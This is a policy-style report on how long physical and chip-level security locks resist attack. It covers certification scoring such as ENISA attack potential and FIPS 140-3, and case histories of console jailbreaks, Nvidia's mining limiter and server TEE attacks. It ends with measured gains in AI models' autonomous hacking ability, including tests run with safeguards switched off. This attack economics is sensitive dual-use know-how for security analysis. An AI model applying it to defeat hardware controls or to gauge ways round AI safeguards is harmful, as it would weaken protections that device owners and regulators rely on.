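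To deal with new techniques, the General Services Administration treats its approval of doors as provisional. It keeps testing approved doors and removes one from the list of approved products if anyone develops a method that defeats it within the specification's rules. This policy is much better than that of Cotterill, who thought one failed attempt had settled the matter for good. However, the removal clause doesn't cover methods that require a forbidden tool, such as a power saw in the forced-entry test. To remove a door because of such a method, the agency would first have to change the specification, which it also reserves the right to do.

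A vault door can stay in use for years after the government takes it off the approved list. NAVFAC reports that the government has extended the deadline for federal agencies and contractors to replace their older, black-label vault doors to October 1, 2035. The specification from 2000 already called for red lettering. If somebody finds a quick way through an approved door, the government can withdraw its approval in a day, but agencies may have to depend on guards and alarms for years while they replace the doors.

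## Scoring time and expertise together for tamper-resistant electronics

Safe testers start timing only once they know how they will try to get in. Laboratories that test smart cards, the small computers in bank cards and passports, score both working out an attack and repeating it on another card. They combine the time with the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge and equipment in a single number. This is probably the closest civilian equivalent of a standard for how long a nuclear lock should hold and against whom.

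The laboratories work under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. An independent laboratory tries to break the product, and a public certification body decides whether to issue a certificate.

### Adding up an attack

The total score for an attack is its "attack potential". The current European rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA assumes that the first attacker writes step-by-step instructions, which somebody else then follows.

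| Factor | Level | Points for working out | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
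| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ | 9 | Automatic High |
| Samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialized | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several bespoke types | 7 | 8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed | 0 | Not allowed |
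| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure, while an expert can invent or adapt one. The knowledge levels depend on how closely the manufacturer guards the information, from documents it shares under a non-disclosure agreement (restricted) to facts only a few individuals know (critical+). Equipment is rated mainly by purchase price, as standard up to €10,000, specialized up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. Special test samples have some protections switched off or contain secrets the evaluator already knows. They speed up the evaluation, but a real attacker would have to obtain them.

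If *I* is the total for working out the attack and *E* the total for repeating it, the attack potential is

S = I + E.

| Total | The product resists attackers with this potential |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

The Common Criteria's three most demanding levels of vulnerability testing require resistance to Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High attackers respectively, according to ICCC's *AVA_VAN in Practice* (2026), a session description from the scheme's annual conference.

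Suppose an expert spends six weeks working out an attack on a bank card, using 20 cards, a restricted document and €50,000 of equipment. A proficient colleague then needs three days, a few cards and the same equipment to repeat it.

| Factor | Working out | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 |
| Samples | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Special test samples | 0 | Not allowed |
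| Total | 16 | 10 |

The total is 26, so the card is rated Moderate unless the laboratory finds an attack with a lower score. Repeating the attack adds no points for knowledge because the instructions already contain whatever the colleague needs from the document.

If every card contains the same master key and the expert extracts it, ENISA gives no points for repeating the attack, so the total falls to 16 and the rating to Basic. A design open to this kind of class break therefore scores much worse than one that gives each card its own key.

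### What the total hides

The points for working out an attack correspond roughly to the development cost *F*, and the points for repeating it to the cost per device *c*. Adding them makes sense if the attacker wants to defeat only one card. An attacker who wants to defeat 10,000 devices cares mostly about the second column, where the imaginary card scores only 10.

Time has a limited effect on the total. Two years of work scores the same 6 points as five months, and time can contribute at most 16 of the 31 points needed for High. The total also can't be converted back into a delay. An expert with bespoke equipment who repeats an attack in ten minutes scores 0 + 4 + 6 = 10, the same as the proficient attacker who took three days.

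The general Common Criteria method has a factor called "window of opportunity", which covers how long an attacker can get at the product. For smart cards, ENISA replaces it with the number of samples, and assumes that attackers can obtain cards and work on them for as long as they like. This is a reasonable assumption for any device its owner might want to attack.

Response time can still matter, because an attack that takes too long to be useful gets an automatic High. ENISA gives the example of a card that holds only its own keys. If the system cancels those keys within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is useless. But if the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

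Scarcity can also earn an automatic High. If the manufacturer makes *n* devices, working out an attack becomes impractical once it needs this many samples:

min(2,000, n / (1 + (log₁₀ n)²)).

The limit is 1,025 samples for 20,000 devices and 60 for 500, so an attack that uses up 70 samples would count as impractical if only 500 devices were made. The same attack on a chip made in the millions would score only 2 points for its samples.

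### Required features in FIPS 140-3

American buyers of cryptographic modules, the chips and boxes that store keys and encrypt data, usually look for a different kind of rating. The US standards agency, NIST, sets the government's requirements for these modules in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3. The standard has four levels, and a module reaches a level by having the features required for it. NIST described the levels as "qualitative" in an early version of the standard.

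Utimaco (2021), which sells such modules, summarizes the physical requirements of the previous version, FIPS 140-2. *Physical Security*, a guide from the chipmaker AMD, explains what changed.

| Level | Main physical requirements in FIPS 140-2 | Changes in FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade equipment | None mentioned |
| 2 | Locks or evidence of tampering | Requirement for individually numbered seals moves to level 3 |
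| 3 | Detection of and response to tampering at covers and doors | Numbered seals where the module uses seals; protection against abnormal conditions, or testing under them |
| 4 | Detection and response around the whole module; protection against abnormal conditions and testing under them | Built-in protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

At level 4, the tamper response has to cover the entire enclosure. As soon as the module detects an intrusion, it must erase all unprotected keys and other secrets. It must also stay secure if someone forces it to run outside its normal temperature or voltage range, or deliberately causes errors.

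None of this produces a delay time. Laboratories check that the tamper response exists and works, but the level doesn't indicate *p*, the chance that a skilled attacker gets through without triggering it. Two level 4 modules could therefore resist attack for very different lengths of time. But a laboratory can check for a feature more consistently than it can estimate how long an unknown expert would need.

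FIPS 140-3 builds on an international standard whose levels, according to ISO/IEC (2020), cover settings from a guarded facility to "a completely unprotected location". The third edition of that standard is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025).

A product can also go through both kinds of evaluation. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) extends scoring to sealed equipment such as payment terminals and the modules that banks use to protect cryptographic keys. It is probably a better model for an enclosure around AI chips than the smart-card rules are.

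### How much depends on the evaluators

The table of points is less precise than it looks because evaluators have to estimate many of the entries. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip and expects that a laboratory will rarely spend more than three months attacking one, so a score for "over four months" is an extrapolation. ENISA allows such a score only when measurements support it, and doesn't accept intuition or a lucky success as evidence.

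Evaluators often estimate the effort of repeating an attack as well, without carrying it out in full. They must ignore their laboratory's private methods and judge how hard the attack would be for an outsider. If they used special test samples, they score the attack with and without them and normally take the lower total.

The manufacturer can dispute the result, and the certification body decides if the two sides can't agree. Even a small disagreement can change the rating. For example, if the imaginary card's first attacker needed to be only proficient, the total would drop from 26 to 23, and the rating from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic.

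Laboratories reduce these differences by working from shared lists of attacks, which a presentation at CARDIS (2012), a smart-card research conference, describes as a way to make evaluations more consistent. According to the presentation, choosing which attacks to try and deciding how to interpret the results are among the most important parts of an evaluation. ENISA requires laboratories to consider at least the attacks on its list and encourages them to look for others.

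The rating still depends on what they find because, as with safes, the lowest-scoring attack sets the result.

### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, reported a flaw in the cryptographic software of Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips. Nobody had noticed the flaw for about 14 years, during which the affected chips went through about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing. Roche used the flaw to extract a secret key from a YubiKey, a small device people use to log in to online accounts.

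Working out an attack can take far longer than repeating it. Roche's project took two years, including a period when it seemed to be over. Someone repeating the attack would need the device for only a few minutes, followed by about 24 hours of computing, which Roche thought further engineering could cut to under an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche's oscilloscope added about €30,000, but Roche was confident that a cheaper one would have been enough.

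These figures give the attack a score of roughly 24 points. Working it out earns about 6 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, and repeating it earns about 4, 2 and 4. Evaluators might add 2 points if the second attacker had to be an expert, and 2 more because Roche had to discover that a similar card on open sale could stand in for the YubiKey. Even 28 would be below the 31 required for High, so the flaw should have kept the chips from passing at that level. The evaluators never found the attack, so the chips' passing doesn't show a fault in the scoring.

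By the formula used earlier for the failed PAL trial, 80 independent failures would suggest that fewer than 4% of similar teams could succeed. The evaluations were hardly independent, since the laboratories worked from similar lists and often tested related products. Even if the figure were right, it would offer little reassurance once a single team had succeeded and published the attack. In late 2024, within months of publication, a team at the security company NCC Group took on a request to reproduce it (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*).

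The case also shows a weakness in how the rules treat time. In 2021 Roche's laboratory published an attack on a Google login key that required about 10 hours with the device and 6 hours of computing. If the computing counts, that attack scores 3 points for the time needed to repeat it, one fewer than the attack on the YubiKey. Yet an owner is much more likely to notice that a key has been missing for 10 hours than for a few minutes.

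### How certificates age

A certificate records how well a product resisted the attacks the testing laboratory knew about at the time. GlobalPlatform, an industry group that writes standards for secure chips, published version 1.0 of its list of attacks, *PSA Certified Attack Methods*, in December 2025. A product that passed before then may not have been tested against every attack on the list.

The score for a known attack can also fall, even if the device hasn't changed. ENISA gives points for the time spent developing a new technique only until a date chosen by the certification bodies. Suppose the technique used on the imaginary card becomes common knowledge, and a proficient attacker can adapt it to the card in under a week. Working out the attack then scores 10 instead of 16, and the total drops from 26 to 20. This lowers the rating two steps, from Moderate to Basic.

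European law now deals with this more explicitly. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, new threats can lead to reassessment of an unchanged product. If the product passes, the certification body confirms or extends its certificate. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. The published report on each product must also list the versions of the evaluation rules that the laboratory used, so buyers can see how old the rules are.

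Withdrawing or replacing a certificate doesn't repair products already in use. After Roche's report, Germany's certification body, the BSI, issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with corrected software. In heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the BSI said that some products containing vulnerable chips could receive updates, while owners of others might have to manage the risk instead.

### Whether AI counts as expertise or equipment

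The scoring rules now in force in Europe give no points for AI assistance. ENISA mentions machine learning only as a technique for analyzing measurements during an attack. Version 2 of its smart-card rules, dated February 2025, mostly clarified who may see a manufacturer's most closely held information. It was based on the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (February 2024). The European Commission made Version 2 binding only in December 2025, and evaluations already under way could keep using the older version. Laboratories are therefore scoring expertise by rules that predate today's AI agents.

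An AI model could still count as equipment, because ENISA's definition includes software and online services. A subscription costing less than €10,000 would presumably be standard equipment. But evaluators normally score only the most advanced category an attack needs, so using the subscription alongside specialized equipment would not raise the total.

Meanwhile, the AI could lower the other scores. Suppose it lets a proficient person work out the attack on the imaginary card in three weeks, when an expert needed six. The time score falls from 5 to 3 and the expertise score from 5 to 2, which lowers the total from 26 to 21, or Enhanced-Basic.

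If the attack required an unreleased AI model, evaluators might classify the model as bespoke equipment because its distribution is controlled. ENISA advises that an attack using bespoke equipment should normally rate at least Moderate. The card could then lose its Moderate rating when the developer released the model to the public.

Industry experts have begun to discuss the problem. O'Donoghue's *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026) lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time needed to find and exploit a vulnerability, but assigns it no points. O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, also criticizes the smart-card method more broadly, saying that it concentrates on physical attacks and barely considers attacks that combine several vulnerabilities, and that evaluators use it for products it was never designed for because they have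 few alternatives. The *Threat Model* of OpenPRoT, a firmware project, already bases its description of attackers on the smart-card rules.

AI has made the expertise score particularly hard to set. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) found that AI had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available to people without special expertise. The program for that autumn's Common Criteria conference (ICCC) in Rome listed the effect of AI on calculating attack potential as a topic of the session *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*. *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (ICCC, 2026) asked whether it still made sense to certify products in the same way. *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, also at ICCC, warned that attackers can use AI to compare old and corrected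 software within minutes and look for new vulnerabilities. A patch may therefore shorten the delay for products that haven't yet received it.

ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 25959, a new standards project to apply attack potential to deep-learning technology. The project covers products that contain AI, rather than attackers who use it, so it does not settle the question.

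Certification bodies could account for AI without a separate score by having laboratories attack products with the best AI tools an outsider could rent, then scoring the time and human expertise still required. Each result would need to include the test date and the name of the AI model, and a more capable model would be a reason to repeat the test.

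## How long locked hardware has lasted in its owners' hands

A certification laboratory rarely spends more than three months attacking a chip. Once a locked device is on sale, anyone can buy as many copies as they can afford and work on them for years, with no guards coming to stop them. An attacker who has seized a weapon or imported a restricted chip is in a similar position. The public has no record of how long nuclear locks withstand such attacks, but it has a long one for game consoles and shorter ones for graphics cards and server processors.

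### Game consoles

Console makers lock their machines so that they run only approved software, mainly to stop people from playing copied games. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) describes the long contest between the makers and the people who break these locks as a game of whack-a-mole.

| Console | On sale | Public defeat | Time | Who did it | Skill and equipment | What one success opened |
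|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | Mid-2002 | About 6 months | Andrew Huang, a graduate student | Expert with a home-made circuit board | Every console made by then |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | 4 years | The group fail0verflow | Team of experts | Nearly every console made by then |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years | Markus Gaasedelen | Expert with purpose-built tools | The original model, with soldering on each console |
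| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | Kate Temkin and colleagues; fail0verflow separately | Experts to find; a few dollars to repeat | Every console made by then |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 | 23 months | A hacker known as SpecterDev, building on others' work | Expert; software only | Consoles with old system software |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 | 16 months | Hackers reportedly helped by an AI coding tool | Complicated, by early reports | Not yet clear |

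Four of the six locks lasted less than two years. The first Xbox was vulnerable to a class break because every console contained the same secret key. The Switch's flaw was in code that Nvidia had built permanently into the main chip, so Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new consoles. It had already sold nearly 18 million.

The PlayStation 5's flaws have mostly been in software, which Sony can update. A break therefore works only on consoles whose owners have avoided the update, and attackers must start again with each new version. *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) describes a video from October 2026 that appears to show a break of the latest version. The Switch 2's lock may turn out to be similar. *The Switch 2 Has Been Jailbroken For The First Time* (Walker, 2026) calls the current methods "convoluted and complicated", and *Nintendo Switch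 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) says the break is not a one-click hack.

The Xbox One lasted far longer than the others. According to Pure Xbox (2026), Microsoft security engineer Tony Chen explained in a 2019 talk how the company had designed it to be harder to attack than earlier models. In 2024 another researcher published an exploit for the part of its software that runs apps, but it did not reach the layers that protect games, and Microsoft fixed the flaw with an update. Gaasedelen's attack was the first public and reproducible one on the hardware itself, according to TechSpot. It targets the first code the chip runs, which no update can change.

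Finding the attack took unusual skill. Gaasedelen could not see what the chip was doing and had to develop new inspection tools, as Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) explains. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the number of restarts in his experiments at between about 100,000 and several million. If each restart took five seconds, for example, 100,000 would take about six days and a million about eight weeks. A machine can do nearly all of that unattended, so the work may have taken much less of Gaasedelen's own time.

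The attack is also harder to spread than the one on the Switch. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use. Particle.news' *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One’s Boot ROM* notes that the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X are unaffected. In the terms used earlier, *F* was very high, and *c* still includes some skilled work per console.

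How long a lock lasts depends on what the attacker wants to do, so a single survival time can leave out several defeats. The Xbox 360 went on sale in November 2005. About six months later, people were playing copied games on it by getting around the protection in its disc drive. Hackers ran their own software on it after 15 months, through a flaw that Microsoft quickly fixed. A hardware attack that Microsoft could not fully fix followed in August 2011, nearly six years after the console went on sale. Rob (2026), in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years*, reports that a developer called Grimdoomer released a lasting break that works through software in October 2026, after almost 21 years.

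### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's mining limiter was closer to enforcement hardware than a console lock is, because it restricted what a chip could compute. In early 2021 people were buying up graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and gamers had trouble finding them. Nvidia designed its RTX 3060 card to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The company said a secure exchange between the chip, its firmware and the driver software would keep owners from removing the limit. It soon added limiters to most of its other gaming cards.

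| Date | Event | Share of full mining speed available |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver that lifts the limit by mistake | Up to 100%, on the RTX 3060 in some computers |
| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner partly gets around the limiter | About 70% |
| May 2022 | NiceHash, a mining company, and then NBMiner get around it completely | About 100% on most cards |
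| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining | Limit no longer matters |

The lock first failed within three weeks, and the attackers needed no skill because Nvidia itself had released a driver that disabled it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. A stronger chip would not have prevented this failure, which was equivalent to a custodian giving away the code.

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole files from Nvidia, demanded that the company remove the limiter, and offered to sell a bypass. NiceHash released its own bypass less than three months later. There is no public evidence that NiceHash used the stolen files, but the theft shows how an attacker can try to avoid part of *F* by stealing the maker's knowledge instead of working it out.

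NiceHash and NBMiner did not publish their development costs. For a miner, *c* was close to zero, because the bypass was a download that worked on every card of the models it covered. At first it did not cover a few newer cards with a revised limiter.

A limiter can fail by degrees, so the date of complete defeat is a poor measure of how well it worked. Ignoring the leaked driver, it withheld about 50% of mining speed for 6 months, 30% for another 8.5, and nothing for the last 4. The average over those 18.5 months is

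(50% × 6 + 30% × 8.5 + 0% × 4) / 18.5 ≈ 30%.

Nvidia's restriction was therefore about three-fifths as strong as designed. That may have been worthwhile for a company that wanted to make its cards less attractive to miners, but it would be less satisfactory for a limit that had to hold completely.

### Protected memory in server processors

Server processors from Intel and AMD can keep a customer's data encrypted in memory so that even the company running the server can't read it. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that lets a remote customer check which software is running. Nvidia offers a similar service for its AI chips.

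Two teams published attacks on this protection within days of each other in autumn 2025. Both attacks used a small circuit board fitted inside the server and also needed control of its software. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. The WireTap group then extended its work to newer machines in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google followed in September 2026 with *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

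| Attack | Published | Reported equipment cost | Main targets and launch dates | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Third-generation Intel Xeon, April 2021; AMD servers of the same era | About 4.5 years |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Third-generation Intel Xeon, April 2021 | About 4.5 years |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon, December 2023; AMD Zen 5 servers, October 2024 | 22 months; 12 months |
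| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory, from late 2022 | Under 4 years |

Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, at least 170 times what they spent. They used only tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated second-hand instruments. Some companies that relied on the technology had argued that physical attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment, but they based their estimate of the bypass cost on the first method researchers had tried.

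The DDRop team's figure of $159 covers the parts for one device in a batch of ten, but not research or assembly. Earlier attacks on current memory could only observe memory traffic, while DDRop can change what the processor reads, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The researchers have released their designs and code, so the next attacker can skip most of the development.

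An attack takes little time once the equipment exists. Extracting a key with WireTap takes about 45 minutes, according to Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. For TEE.fail, Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports three minutes and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports about 15, though the two figures may cover different stages of the attack. DDRop takes minutes to install, and one of its uses succeeds on about half of attempts. If the attacker can fail without consequence, five attempts give about a 97% chance of success, but this calculation would not hold for a device that responds to tampering.

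Whether one successful attack works on every unit depends on the attacker's goal. Reading a particular customer's data requires a device in the server that holds it. Forging attestations is much easier to repeat. Chuang and colleagues extracted one Intel key and could then sign false statements for any processor, making an unprotected machine appear protected. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. Intel could presumably cancel a key it knew had leaked, but an attacker who kept quiet might use one for a long time.

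The makers replied that they had never promised protection against this kind of attack. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD calls physical attacks out of scope and says it plans no fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel leaves its earlier position unchanged. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it could not correct the encryption by updating existing processors.

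This reply is partly fair, because the makers expected these servers to be kept in guarded data centers, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that such sites resist these attacks better. But many customers chose the technology so that they would not have to trust whoever held the machine. Wombatech (2025) criticizes companies large and small for exaggerating what the technology could do. Attacks by the holder have to be in scope for any hardware that must restrain its holder.

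Intel's earlier version for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up that resistance on servers to protect up to a terabyte.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates to fix the flaw behind a different physical attack, even though the company maintains that the attack was outside the protection it promised. In November 2026, AMD announced a separate line of chips designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. It is too early for these chips to have a field record.

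Keeping attackers away from a machine does not always protect its secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack, published in May 2026, that extracts a basic secret from AMD server processors launched in March 2021. Those processors had lasted a little over five years without a public attack of that kind.

### Secret breaks and unequal effort

All of these times run to the first public defeat. Somebody may have succeeded earlier and kept quiet:

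public survival time = time to first success + time kept secret.

The time until a break becomes public is therefore an upper limit on how long the lock held, and someone could have broken it privately much earlier. A government that could read protected memory in foreign data centers would have good reason not to publish its method. Firms that unlock phones for the police also keep their methods secret. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) reports a break published that June, but the six years between public breaks are weak evidence that nobody had a private one.

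Hobbyists have reasons for secrecy too. Hawking notes that breaking a console's lock is illegal in the United States, apart from exemptions the government reviews every three years. Publishing a flaw also prompts the maker to fix it. Zwiezen (2026), in *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6*, describes a well-known PlayStation hacker who decided to quit after other people reported an important bug to Sony. The dispute put a planned release of Linux for newer consoles in doubt. The dispute makes sense only if hackers sometimes keep usable flaws secret, so the published dates of console defeats are probably somewhat later than the actual defeats.

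A long survival may also mean that few capable people tried. The PlayStation 3 is the best example. Sony at first let owners install Linux on it, which satisfied many of the hobbyists who would otherwise have attacked it. Sony removed the option in April 2010, and the group fail0verflow presented its break that December. The group argued that the console had seemed secure mainly because people like its members had been content to leave it alone. But George Hotz had published a partial break in January, before Sony removed Linux, so this can't be the whole explanation.

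The same doubt applies to the Xbox One, which may not have faced determined attack for all of its 12 years on the market. From 2016 Microsoft let owners run their own programs on it for a small fee, so hobbyists had less reason to defeat it. Pirates also had less to gain, because many of its main games were available for ordinary computers. The design was probably very good as well, since Gaasedelen needed new tools and a great many attempts to defeat it.

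Effort would be a better measure than calendar time. If one skilled person takes 12 years to break console A and ten take two years to break console B, A has withstood 12 person-years of work and B has withstood 20. B may therefore be the stronger design, even though it was broken ten years sooner. Nobody collects such figures for hobbyists, so the PlayStation 3's four years can't be converted into person-years.

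A list of famous breaks also has the opposite bias. It makes locks look weaker than they are, because journalists report defeats and devices that nobody defeats get little attention. The Xbox One S and Xbox One X, on sale since 2016 and 2017, are not in the table above because they have no public hardware defeat. Including them would raise the average but would not show how much effort they had withstood.

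Motives matter most when applying these results to a government. Console hackers usually want to run their own software or copied games, miners wanted money, and academics want results they can publish. A state that had seized a weapon or imported thousands of restricted chips would have more money than any of them and could order specialists to keep working. It might also care more about reliability than academics do, since they need only one working demonstration for a paper.

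### Survival compared with useful life

A lock may only need to hold while the device is worth attacking. A rough measure of a console's useful life is the time until its successor goes on sale. For the mining limiter, it is the time until Ethereum stopped using mining. For servers, it is the time large cloud companies take to write off the cost of the servers, which this report assumes is six years.

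| Device | Useful life | How long the lock held | Share of useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 4 years | About 6 months | 12% |
| Switch | 8 years | 13 months | 14% |
| Fifth-generation Intel Xeon | 6 years | 22 months | 31% |
| PlayStation 3 | 7 years | 4 years | 58% |
| Third-generation Intel Xeon | 6 years | 4.5 years | 75% |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | 18.5 months | 14 months to complete defeat | 77% |
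| Xbox One | 7 years | Over 12 years | All of it |

Only the Xbox One stayed locked until after production ended. Microsoft had stopped making all versions of the console by the end of 2020, more than five years before Gaasedelen's talk. The attack now mostly interests people who want to study or preserve the console.

A console lock that eventually fails can still be worth its cost, because a new game earns much of its money soon after release and the console maker benefits from every month without piracy. Nuclear weapons lose their value much more slowly. They stay in service for decades, so a lock that held for four years after a theft would cover only a small part of the time the weapon was dangerous.

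These shares also flatter the locks, because they start from the day the first unit went on sale. Most owners bought theirs later. If a maker sells units at a steady rate and someone defeats the design after time *T*, the lock has protected the average unit sold by then for only

T/2.

If sales were steady between launch and the announcement of an attack, the average Switch sold in that period had been with its owner for less than seven months when the attack became public, and the average fifth-generation Xeon for about 11 months. A server bought the day before the TEE.fail announcement had one day before the attack was public, and perhaps six years of service left.

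## Measured effects of AI on attack time and expertise

People without AI agents defeated most of the locks in that record. A delay rating depends on how long an attack takes and how skilled the attacker must be, and several groups have measured how AI changes both. Nearly all of their tests are on software and networks, so the results don't automatically apply to a locked chip or weapon.

### Task length, elapsed time and cost

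The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the longest task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled human would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses self-contained hacking tasks. Human experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks, and AISI uses expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 16 minutes.

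If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d).

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time *d* at 8 months, which multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by nearly 6 in a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Lyptus Research, a separate group that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

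AISI's tasks are now too short to measure the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI tightly limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Time horizons are measured in person-hours, so they don't show how many elapsed hours a defense would hold. AISI's tests on simulated company networks, which it calls ranges, come closer to showing this. Among models released up to February 2026, the best run on one range completed 22 of 32 steps, which AISI equates to about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole range. A later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts.

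AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
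|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute, which built these defenses, had expected the range to hold for much longer.

Twelve successes in a row are also stronger evidence than a failed trial or two. The formula used earlier for failed teams works in reverse here, and puts the true success rate at no less than

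0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

with 95% confidence, at least for this network under these conditions.

The conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model therefore did not have to finish before defenders responded. A company that noticed the intrusion within an hour might have stopped even the fastest run.

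AISI also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to elicit prohibited hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can also download open-weight models and run them without the developer's monitoring. AISI found that the best of these trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from an earlier gap of six to ten months. Safeguards on the leading models may therefore delay a determined attacker by only months.

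### Results on real products

A range is still an artificial network, but Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses real software and devices, including physical phones and routers, with most of their usual defenses in place. The model gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, but no hint about where a weakness might be.

Irregular, a security testing company, sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two of the models that AISI tested.

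| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
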